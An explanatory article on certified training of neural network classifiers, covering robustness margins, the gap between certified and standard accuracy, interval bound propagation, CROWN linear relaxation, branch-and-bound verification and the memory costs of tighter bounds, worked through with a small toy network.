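# Robustness margins and the gap between certified and standard accuracy in certified training

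## What is the robustness margin, and how does it decide certified accuracy?

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks whose predictions a program can afterwards prove stable under small changes to the input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the changes are small shifts in pixel values. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), two groups independently found that models can be vulnerable to altered inputs. One showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by adding a perturbation to the input. The other found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term *adversarial example* for an input that looks unchanged to a person but makes the network err.

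Many early defences withstood the attacks known when they were proposed but failed against stronger attacks published later. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave this history as their reason for wanting proofs, because a defence tested only against heuristic attacks may not have made the network any more robust.

### Classifiers and perturbation sets

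A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel values, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. A neural network computes its logits by alternating linear maps with a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLUs make the network piecewise linear, and the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. Without the ReLUs, the network would be a single linear map, and we could compute its robustness with a formula.

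A guarantee must state which changes to an input x it covers. It usually covers a ball, which contains every point x′ whose distance from x is at most a perturbation radius ε. In the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the ball is a box in which every pixel value can change by up to ε at once. In the ℓ2 norm, distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to one pixel reduces how much the others can change.

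The choice of norm matters because the same change can have very different sizes in different norms. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets each number move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. If they all move that far, the Euclidean length of the change is about 1.74, roughly 55 times the radius. Tjeng and colleagues restrict the ball to valid images, since no pixel can be darker than black. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) cautions that a norm ball describes what an adversary can do, not what people perceive as similar. For example, a photograph moved sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person but may lie far outside the ball.

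### The margin and its sign

Let y be the true label of x. At any point x′ in the ball B(x, ε), the correct class leads a rival class i by f_y(x′) − f_i(x′), where f_i is the logit of class i; the lead is negative if the rival is ahead. The robustness margin is the smallest lead over all rivals and all permitted points:

m(x, y, ε) = min over x′ in B(x, ε) of min over i ≠ y of [ f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) ]

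*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses this form and counts the network as robust at x if the value is above zero. If the smallest lead is positive, the correct class is ahead of every rival throughout the ball, so the network predicts y at every point. If it is negative, a rival wins at at least one point in the ball. A value of zero means a tie, which does not count as robust.

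The robustness margin can never exceed the lead at the unperturbed input, because that input belongs to its own ball. An input that the network already gets wrong therefore never has a positive margin. Raising ε can only lower the margin or leave it unchanged, because the bigger ball contains the smaller one.

Some papers define the margin with the opposite sign. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) maximises the rival's lead over the correct class and calls an input robust if the result is below zero. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) follows the same convention. Only the sign differs, so an upper bound on the margin in those papers corresponds to a lower bound here.

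A network small enough to solve by hand makes the definition concrete. It has one input x with nominal value 0, radius ε = 1, and two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The logit of the correct class is 1.5 minus both units, and the logit of the only rival is fixed at 0. The lead of the correct class is therefore

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

One of the two units is always zero and the other equals |x|, so the lead is 1.5 − |x|, which is largest at the nominal input. Between −1 and 1, the lead is smallest at the two ends, where it is 0.5. The robustness margin at ε = 1 is therefore 0.5, and the network is robust. At ε = 2 the margin would be −0.5, and the network would not be robust.

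Both hidden units are unstable over this interval, meaning their inputs can be negative or positive. Tjeng and colleagues explain that a ReLU whose input stays positive acts as the identity, and one whose input stays negative outputs zero, so a verifier can treat either as linear. An exact verifier must consider both cases for each unstable unit.

### Three quantities called "margin"

Papers use the word "margin" for at least three things. The *logit margin* is the lead over the highest-scoring other class at the unperturbed input, and one run of the network is enough to compute it. The *robustness margin* is the smallest value of that lead over the whole perturbation set. The *distance to the decision boundary* is the size of the smallest change in input space that alters the prediction. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls this distance the "input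 space margin".

Multiplying every logit by ten makes every lead ten times larger but does not move the boundary, because the order of the classes, and therefore the prediction, stays the same at every point.

| Quantity | Toy network | All logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin at x = 0 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Robustness margin at ε = 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Distance to the decision boundary | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the toy network the logit margin and the distance are both 1.5, because the tent falls by one unit of logit per unit of input. After the rescaling they differ. For a linear classifier with score w·x, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) gives the Euclidean distance to the boundary as |w·x| divided by the length of w. This distance depends on the direction of the weights but not on their scale. So the sign of a robustness margin can be compared between networks but its size can't,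 and margins of 5 and 0.5 don't show which of two networks is harder to fool.

For a correctly classified input, the distance to the decision boundary is the radius up to which the robustness margin stays positive. In the toy network, the margin at radius ε is 1.5 − ε, so the distance is 1.5.

The logit margin is not tied to the distance in this way. An input with a logit margin of 4 is only 0.4 units from the boundary if the margin falls by 10 per unit of input, while an input with a margin of 1 is a full unit away if its margin falls by 1 per unit. Ngnawé and colleagues proved that a threshold on the logit margin can separate robust from non-robust inputs at every radius if and only if the margin and the distance rank all inputs in the same order. They then tested how closely the two rankings agree in robustly trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, estimating each distance with an attack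 that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The rank correlation reached 0.86, though it was much weaker for two of the CIFAR-10 models. In models where the correlation is strong, a small logit margin is a useful warning that an input may not be robust, but it proves nothing about any single input, and the distances in the study were themselves only estimates.

Wu and Yu use "minimum margin" differently, to mean the smallest distance from any training example to the decision boundary rather than the smallest logit lead over perturbations. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The minimum margin rose during training while the average distance fell, sharply in the first few passes over the data and slowly afterwards, and most images moved closer to the boundary.

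### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training chooses the network's parameters θ so that the cross-entropy loss is small on average over unperturbed inputs. This loss depends on the logits only through the leads: it is log(1 + the sum over rivals of e^(−lead)), which shrinks towards zero as the correct class pulls ahead. Robust training replaces the loss at each input by the largest loss anywhere in its ball:

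min over θ of E[ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here E is the average over the data and L is the loss. The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging perturbation, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage. The average is still over natural data, so, as Zhao notes, the objective targets stability around typical inputs rather than across the whole input space.

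In the toy network, the loss is about 0.20 at the nominal input and 0.47 at the worst point of the ball. Multiplying the logits by ten lowers the worst-case loss to about 0.007, but the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. A low worst-case loss does imply robustness, but once the loss is low enough to do so, its exact value partly reflects the scale of the logits.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly during training for networks of useful size, so methods approximate it from above or below. *Adversarial training* approximates it from below by training on a perturbed input found by an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the loss fastest, moving the result back into the ball if it has left. The perturbed input is one point in the ball, so its loss is at most the true maximum.

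It is hard to know how much smaller, and the toy network shows how an attack can miss. At x = 0, both hidden units have an input of exactly zero, where common software sets the slope of the ReLU to zero. A PGD attack that starts from the nominal input therefore has a gradient of zero, never moves, and returns a lead of 1.5. It would return the same 1.5 at ε = 2, where the network is not robust. An attack that starts from x = 0.1 moves straight to the edge. This is one reason practitioners use several random starting points, and Zhao warns that a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness.

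*Certified training* approximates the maximum from above. It computes a proved lower bound on each lead over the whole ball and puts those bounds into the cross-entropy in place of the leads themselves. Smaller leads mean a larger loss, so the result is at least as large as the true worst case:

adversarial loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified loss

If the certified loss of a training example is below log 2, about 0.69, the sum inside the logarithm is less than one, so every bounded lead must be positive and the example is certified. However, the network has to satisfy a bound that may be far more pessimistic than the true worst case. Melis and colleagues report that adversarial training tends to give networks with better standard accuracy that are hard to verify, while training purely on a certified bound gives networks that are easier to verify but less accurate. The leading methods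 now combine the two losses.

### Attacks bound the margin from above, verifiers from below

The robustness margin is the smallest lead over all permitted points, so testing a finished network at any one of them gives an upper bound on the margin. In the toy network, an attack that tries x = 0.6 finds a lead of 0.9, so the margin is at most 0.9. This doesn't prove that the network is robust around this input, because the lead could be negative at a point the attack didn't try. If the attack had found a negative lead, that one counterexample would have proved that the network is not robust there.

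A verifier proves a lower bound on the margin, called the *certified margin*. If this bound is positive, the input is robust. Suppose a verifier can prove only that the toy network's margin is at least −0.5. The bound is correct, since the actual margin is 0.5, but it is too loose to prove robustness. The verifier therefore returns "unknown", and a robust input goes uncertified.

The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) borrows two terms from logic for this. A proof method is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can prove everything that is true. All the verifiers that matter here are sound: they may fail to certify a robust input, but they never certify a fragile one. Maleki and Adibi put it as an absence of false positives, because a certified margin is a true bound and cannot be positive when the actual margin is not. (The survey counts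 a *violation* as the positive case, so there the same errors swap names.)

Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Tjeng and colleagues built one by writing the network as a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU has its own yes-or-no variable. For an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier, at ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, the verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test samples and certified the rest, so the network's robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%.

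Such exact results are the exception because exact verification is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time of complete verifiers grows exponentially with network size. *SoK* (2020), a systematic review of certified robustness, reports that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to certify even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could certify. Evaluators therefore set a time limit, which for Tjeng and colleagues was usually 1,200 seconds per input. A complete verifier that runs out of time leaves the input undecided, as an incomplete verifier may.

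Both kinds of bound on the margin have counterparts for distance. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) uses binary search to find the *certified radius*, the largest ε at which the certified margin is still positive. For the toy network, the search would return 1.5 with exact margins and a smaller radius with looser bounds. An attack gives the matching upper bound on the distance, which is the size of the smallest successful perturbation it finds.

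The gap between the two can be wide. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) measured it on MNIST. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest perturbation PGD found. For networks trained against a certified bound, the factor was below 1.5. These are medians over only ten images, so the exact factors are uncertain, but the smaller gap is consistent with the purpose of certified training, which is to produce networks on which the verifier's bound is close to the true value.

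### From margins to accuracies

Summing these verdicts over a test set gives four accuracies for one network at one radius:

- **Standard accuracy** is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly. Papers also call it natural or clean accuracy.
- **Adversarial accuracy** is the share that it still classifies correctly after a given attack.
- **True robust accuracy** is the share with a positive robustness margin.
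- **Certified accuracy** is the share with a positive certified margin, so that the network is both correct and provably robust.

Usage varies here too. Tjeng and colleagues, for example, write "adversarial accuracy" for what this list calls true robust accuracy.

The ordering comes from looking at one input at a time. If an input has a positive certified margin, its robustness margin is positive as well, because the certified margin is a lower bound. If its robustness margin is positive, no attack inside the ball can succeed, because there is nothing to find. Counting inputs gives

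certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy.

True robust accuracy also never exceeds standard accuracy, because a positive margin requires a correct prediction at the unperturbed input. The same is true of adversarial accuracy if the evaluator counts an already misclassified input as a successful attack, as is usual.

Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the verifier. Maleki and Adibi show how much the verifier can matter. They tried to certify an MNIST network with two incomplete methods, one based on linear programming and one based on semidefinite programming, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. The semidefinite method alone certified 22% of the inputs. Running the linear programming method first, and the semidefinite one only on the remaining inputs, raised the figure to 36% for the same network, partly because the semidefinite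 solver failed to converge on some inputs that the linear programming method could handle. The upper limit on robust accuracy for these inputs was 48%, 12 points above the combined result.

Certified accuracy also depends on the true label, which a certificate does not supply. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for checking claims about neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, states its margin certificate for the label that the network *predicts*, the only label available once the network is in use. Such a certificate proves that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that a model that is confidently wrong at an input, and has a certificate there, will remain confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy does not count these cases as successes because the evaluator can check predictions against the test labels, but a user with a new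 photograph has no true label to check against.

### The gap and the accuracy cost

People discussing a "robustness–accuracy trade-off" can easily confuse two differences in accuracy. The *certified-accuracy gap* is a network's standard accuracy minus its certified accuracy. The *accuracy drop* is the standard accuracy of an ordinarily trained network minus that of a network trained for certification.

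Suppose a network with certified training classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, an attack succeeds on 20 of those 80, and a verifier certifies 45. The gap between standard and certified accuracy is 35 points. The network is not robust on 20 of these 35 images, since the attack found counterexamples. The other 15 are undecided, because each may have an adversarial example that the attack missed or may be robust without the verifier being able to prove it. In general, the gap has two parts. Standard minus true robust accuracy is due to the network, and true robust minus certified accuracy is due to the verifier. A better verifier can shrink only the second part. If an ordinary network classifies 92 of the same images correctly, certified training has lowered standard accuracy by 12 points, regardless of the verifier.

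Neither the gap between standard and certified accuracy nor the drop in standard accuracy from certified training means much alone. A classifier that gives every image the same answer is perfectly robust, so it has no gap, but on CIFAR-10, with its ten equally common classes, its standard and certified accuracy are both 10%. The ordinary network in *Adaptive Certified Training* reaches 91.84% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its average certified radius is practically zero. Its drop is zero by definition, because it is the baseline, and its gap at any sizeable radius is nearly its whole accuracy. A network in the same comparison with purely certified training has certificates that cover far more, but it classifies only 48.94% of unperturbed images correctly, a drop of about 43 points.

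## How can the margin be bounded without checking every perturbation?

A verifier cannot test every point in the ball around an image because there are infinitely many, but it can use the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. On any region where the network is a single linear map, finding the smallest lead is a linear program. A computer can solve each program quickly, but the number of regions makes it difficult to solve them all.

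### Why exact computation is out of reach

A ReLU is active when it passes its input through and inactive when it outputs zero. If we fix the state of every ReLU, the network becomes one linear map, and the inputs that produce that pattern of states are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The robustness margin is the smallest lead across all patterns that occur in the ball. With n unstable ReLUs there can be up to 2^n patterns, or about a billion for 30 units and 10^90 for 300.

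The toy network's two ReLUs have four conceivable activation patterns, but only two matter, because exactly one unit is active at every x except 0. In a large network, working out which patterns can occur is part of the problem.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in an allowed set makes a network's output violate a stated linear property, such as the correct class scoring higher than a rival. A method that always decided this quickly would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. If a violating input exists, it is a short proof of fragility that can be checked quickly, but nobody knows of an equally short proof of robustness that works for every robust input.

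The hardness half of the argument encodes a logic problem, 3-SAT, as a network. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. If an input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 when at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 when all three are 0, so a single ReLU can evaluate a clause. The sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses only when every clause is satisfied. A program that could always decide quickly whether the sum can reach that number would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

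Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of this argument. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a violating input and checking it, but they had not shown that such an input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU and solve the remaining linear program. The missing limit on the number of digits follows from their proof. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, so the difficulty comes from the on/off choices of the unstable ReLUs rather than from depth.

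These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier. Katz and colleagues proved properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs, and found that their program could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. But *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Katz and colleagues' program can take several hours to find the smallest adversarial perturbation for a network with five inputs and 300 neurons. Image classifiers are far larger. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained three in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, and on CIFAR-10 the smallest has about 8,300 hidden units and the largest has 230,000. Certified training also needs a bound for every training image at every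 step, so the bound has to be quick to compute.

### Interval bound propagation

Of the bounding methods in common use, interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, using the intervals from one layer to calculate those of the next. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, each pixel's starting interval is its nominal value plus or minus ε.

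Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r, half its width. A linear layer with weights W and biases b changes them as follows:

new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius covers the worst case, in which every incoming value moves in the direction that pushes the output furthest, so the contributions add up regardless of the signs of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the two ends of the new interval.

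In the toy network at ε = 1, the inputs to the hidden units are x and −x, each with centre 0 and radius 1. The ReLU maps the interval from −1 to 1 onto 0 to 1, so each unit's output has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The lead is 1.5 minus the sum of the two outputs, so its centre is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and its radius is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. IBP therefore bounds the lead between −0.5 and 1.5, which makes the certified margin −0.5, although the true margin is 0.5.

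The value −0.5 would require both hidden units to output 1 at once. This can't happen, because the first outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, but IBP bounds each unit separately and so can't rule it out. For a radius ε, the IBP bound is 1.5 − 2ε, which is positive only when ε is below 0.75. The certified radius is half the true distance of 1.5.

Bounding each logit separately can make the bound on the lead unnecessarily loose, but this is easy to avoid. Suppose the correct class has the logit h + 0.5 and a rival has the logit h, where h is a hidden unit with values between 0 and 1. The lead is always 0.5. If we bound the logits separately, the correct class can be as low as 0.5 and the rival as high as 1, so the lower bound on the lead is −0.5. Gowal and colleagues instead subtract the rival's last-layer weights from those of the correct class, then bound the lead directly.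 The two copies of h cancel, and the bound is 0.5.

Calculating the IBP bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. Gowal and colleagues argued for using IBP in training mainly because of this and their finding that a network trained on the bound can adapt until the bound is fairly tight.

### How the error grows with depth and width

On an untrained network, IBP is usually much looser than it was on the toy network. Linear layers alone are enough to cause this looseness. If we removed the ReLUs from the toy network, the lead would be 1.5 − x + x, which is 1.5 everywhere, but IBP would still subtract 2ε.

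Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analysed this error in deep linear networks, which are stacks of linear layers with no ReLUs between them. For weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the two radii are

exact radius = |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε

IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

where ε stands for a vector with the perturbation radius in every coordinate. The exact formula multiplies the matrices first, so positive and negative terms can cancel before the absolute value is taken. IBP takes absolute values at every layer, so nothing cancels. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius the *tightness*. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that its bounds are almost useless.

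IBP's overestimate can grow with depth, as it does in a network where each layer outputs the sum and difference of its two inputs. If the inputs a and b each have radius ε, then the first layer's outputs, a + b and a − b, each have radius 2ε. The second layer returns 2a and 2b, whose true radius is also 2ε, but IBP gives 4ε because it treats a + b and a − b as if they could vary independently. Each further pair of layers doubles the overestimate, so after ten layers the IBP radius is 32 times the true radius.

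Width matters because each entry of a product of two matrices is a sum with one term per hidden unit. If the terms have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the size of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms, while the sum of their absolute values grows in proportion to that number. For two layers with independent Gaussian weights and 100 hidden units between them, the tightness is about one eighth. Mao and colleagues proved that in deep linear networks at initialisation, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Their result applies to a ReLU network only for perturbations too small to switch any ReLU on or off. They also give an example of a small ReLU network whose true margin over a box of inputs is 0.3, but IBP's lower bound is −0.6.

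IBP is exact only under strict conditions. In a two-layer linear network, the products of weights along different paths from the same input to the same output must never have opposite signs. Non-negative weights satisfy this automatically. Mao and colleagues show that a network that meets this condition, with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, can choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in its overall matrix freely. For d = 100, that is 199 signs out of 10,000. Training a network to make IBP tight therefore removes much of its freedom to fit the data, which is one reason certified training lowers standard accuracy.

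### Linear relaxation and CROWN

To recover the cancellations, a verifier has to record how each neuron depends on earlier ones. Linear relaxation does this by placing each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose we know that the input z to an unstable ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph lies on or above it everywhere in between:

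ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

From below, any line az with a slope a between 0 and 1 is valid. Stable ReLUs need no approximation.

CROWN, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses these lines to bound the lead by working backwards from the output:

1. Write the lead as a linear function of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each of those outputs by one of its two lines. For a lower bound on the lead, this is the lower line where the coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
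3. Substitute the layer's weights and biases. The result is a linear function of the outputs of the previous layer, with all terms in the same variable added together.
4. Repeat until only the input x is left.

The result is a linear function a·x + c that lies on or below the lead throughout the ball. Its minimum over the ball is a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖, where x₀ is the nominal input. For an ℓ∞ ball, ‖a‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and for an ℓ2 ball it is their Euclidean length. The method takes absolute values only in this last step, so terms of opposite sign can cancel first. The bound is exact if the network has no unstable ReLUs.

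In the toy network at ε = 1, both hidden units have l = −1 and u = 1. Both also have the coefficient −1 in the lead, so we bound each from above with its upper line, (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and (−x + 1)/2 for the second. The x terms cancel when we add the lines, leaving 1. The lead is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is the true margin. At a general radius ε, the lines add up to ε, so the bound is 1.5 − ε and the certified radius is 1.5, twice the radius certified with IBP.

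Linear relaxation is rarely exact in larger networks, and how loose it is depends partly on the slope of the lower line. The area between the ReLU and the line az is al²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − a)u²/2 to the right. The total changes linearly with a, so it is smallest at either a = 0 or a = 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and a = 0 otherwise. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 units, the new rule raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and roughly doubled the computing time. The larger radius is still only about a fifth of 2/255, the smaller of the two radii at which researchers usually evaluate certified training on CIFAR-10.

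Choosing the lower line's slope to minimize the relaxation's area doesn't always give the best bound on the margin. Suppose the lead is 0.5 + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals 0.5 + |x|, and x ranges from −1 to 2. The true margin is 0.5, and IBP finds it exactly because each unit is at least zero. The rule of Zhang and colleagues gives the first unit the lower line x and the second the lower line 0, so the bound on the lead is 0.5 + x, which falls to −0.5 at x = −1. With a = 0 for both units, CROWN also proves 0.5. CROWN is usually tighter than IBP, but it can be looser with some choices of lines.

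The lines also depend on l and u, so the verifier has to compute l and u first. Zhang and colleagues do this by running the same backward procedure for every neuron in every layer, starting from the first layer. For m layers of n neurons each, they put the total time at order m²n³, whereas *SoK* lists interval bounds at order mn². Ignoring constants, the difference is a factor of about mn, or roughly 7,000 for the CIFAR-10 network above. Storing the coefficients also takes memory. CROWN-IBP, a compromise that needs less computation, takes l and u from IBP and runs the backward pass only for the final output.

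The same procedure works for other activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, as long as two lines can enclose the function between l and u. Only the sign of the final bound counts, so the arithmetic needs some care when the bound is close to zero. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, built a version that lets the owner of a network and the owner of an image compute the bound together without revealing the network or the image to each other. They point out that the backward recursion amplifies small numerical errors, which can give such a bound the wrong sign.

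### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose to prove robustness, the verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately. In the toy network, we can split the interval from −1 to 1 at x = 0. On the right half, where x lies between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs between 0 and 1, and the second outputs exactly 0 because its input −x is never positive. IBP now gives a lead of at least 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The left half gives the same bound by symmetry. The certified margin is the smaller of the two bounds, 0.5, so a single split makes IBP exact in this example.

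The split works because it fixes the state of both ReLUs. It also makes IBP exact at other radii. The bound on each half is 1.5 − ε, so the certified radius rises from 0.75 to 1.5. At ε = 2 the bound is −0.5, which is again the true margin.

Branch and bound applies this idea systematically. The verifier computes a bound for the whole ball, and if it is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and bounds two subproblems separately, one in which the unit's input is at least zero and one in which it is at most zero. A subproblem with a positive bound needs no further work. If the verifier finds a point with a negative lead, that point is a counterexample and the search ends. It splits any remaining subproblems again. The method is complete because each split fixes at least one more ReLU, so repeated splitting eventually produces subproblems in which the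 network is linear, and a linear program solves these exactly.

In the worst case, the verifier still has to examine 2^n subproblems for n unstable ReLUs. A tighter bound can let the verifier prove a subproblem without splitting it further. If 20 ReLUs are still unstable in that subproblem, this avoids up to about a million cases. But a tighter bound takes longer to compute, and the verifier computes one for every subproblem it opens, so the tightest available bound isn't necessarily the fastest overall.

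Current complete verifiers run linear or other convex relaxations inside branch and bound. Well-known examples are α,β-CROWN, which builds on CROWN, and MN-BaB. A complete search can prove robustness and also find counterexamples that attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight that their network still classified correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same permitted size, 0.1, that made the network classify it as a two.

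Despite this progress, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that hard cases often remain infeasible with a reasonable amount of computation. How often a verifier runs out of time depends heavily on how the network was trained. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, ran the verifier MN-BaB for up to 1,000 seconds per input on CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network used to compare most certified training methods. It certified none of the first ten inputs for the adversarially trained versions, so the benchmark lists their certified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten inputs are a small sample, but the contrast with certified training is large. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 2/255. The undecided share is adversarial accuracy minus certified accuracy.

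| Training method | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72 points |
| MTL-IBP, which mixes a PGD loss with an IBP loss | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28 points |
| IBP | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 points |

About 11 of the 10,000 test images are undecided for the IBP-trained network, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. The true robust accuracy of the adversarially trained network could be almost anywhere between zero and 72%.

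Gowal and colleagues gave their exact solver ten minutes per image, then tried a linear relaxation, and counted the image as attackable if neither method could determine whether it was robust. A longer time limit or a faster computer can therefore raise a network's certified accuracy without any change to the network.

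## Why do tighter bounds need so much more memory?

Linear relaxation fills memory because it records how each neuron depends on earlier ones. If a verifier's intermediate results are too large for the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), giving it more time doesn't help. This limit matters most in training, where a program bounds many images at once and has to keep its intermediate results until it has worked out how to change the weights.

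### What the program has to store

IBP keeps two numbers for each neuron and computes each layer's intervals using only those of the layer before. CROWN keeps a row of coefficients for each neuron it bounds, with one entry for every neuron in the earlier layer that the backward calculation has reached. These coefficients allow terms to cancel, which makes the bound tighter.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library that derives linear bounds for almost any network automatically, much as standard software derives gradients. When the library bounds p neurons by working backwards to a layer of q neurons, the coefficients form a p × q matrix. It can also work forwards from the input, in which case each layer has a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input.

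Consider a convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 neurons, or 65,536 neurons in all. A 32-bit number takes four bytes, which gives the following figures for this layer:

| What the program stores | One image | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP: two numbers per neuron | 0.5 MB | 67 MB |
| Coefficients of 10 outputs back to this layer | 2.6 MB | 0.34 GB |
| Coefficients of 200 outputs back to this layer | 52 MB | 6.7 GB |
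| Coefficients of every neuron back to 3,072 inputs | 0.8 GB | 103 GB |
| Coefficients of every neuron back to an equally large layer | 17 GB | 2.2 TB |

The largest matrix takes about 33,000 times as much memory as the IBP bounds. The figures are for one matrix, and a program that computes separate lower and upper bounds needs two. The relaxation lines depend on each image's intervals, so each image needs its own coefficients and memory grows in proportion to the batch size.

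This dense accounting assumes that any neuron may depend on any other. In a convolutional network, a neuron depends only on a small patch of the layer before. With 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels, its row has 576 nonzero entries instead of 65,536, and software that stores only the patches needs 0.15 GB rather than 17 GB. Two layers back, the patch is 5 × 5 and storage takes 0.42 GB. The patch gets two pixels wider with each further layer, so the saving shrinks with depth, and it shrinks faster in networks that reduce the image resolution between layers.

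### Why training needs more memory than testing

When a verifier tests a trained network, it can delete most of what it computes, because it no longer needs a neuron's coefficients once it has the neuron's lower and upper bounds. Xu and colleagues' procedure clears each matrix as soon as it has passed the contents back to the previous layer.

The verifier can also bound the neurons in groups. With 1,000 neurons at a time, the 17 GB matrix becomes a series of 66 matrices of at most 0.26 GB each. The bounds are exactly the same, and the only drawback is that the GPU does less of the work in parallel.

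Training also needs the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with each weight. One step of the backward pass multiplies the current coefficients A by the slopes of the relaxation lines and then by the layer's weights W. The effect of a small change in W depends on A, so the program needs A again when it computes the gradient. Automatic differentiation therefore keeps the matrices from every step. The slopes depend on the bounds of the hidden neurons, which were computed by separate backward passes, so the program has to keep the matrices from those passes too.

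For a network with ten hidden layers of 65,536 neurons each, full CROWN produces one large matrix for each of the 45 pairs of layers. In dense form, these matrices total about 770 GB for a single image. A test needs only one or two of them at a time, or parts of them.

Bounding neurons in groups saves much less memory during training because the gradient still needs the coefficients of every group. The program could delete each group's coefficients and recompute them when the gradient calculation reaches that group, but this would repeat slow work for every image at every step. If one bound takes a minute, testing the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about a week on one machine. Training for 350 passes over the 50,000 training images would take 33 years, even without recomputation.

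Splitting the batch of images works better. The loss is an average over images, so the program can process a few at a time and add up their gradients. This could reduce the 103 GB in the table to 0.8 GB, but no further, because one image is the smallest possible batch.

### Memory also depends on the unstable units

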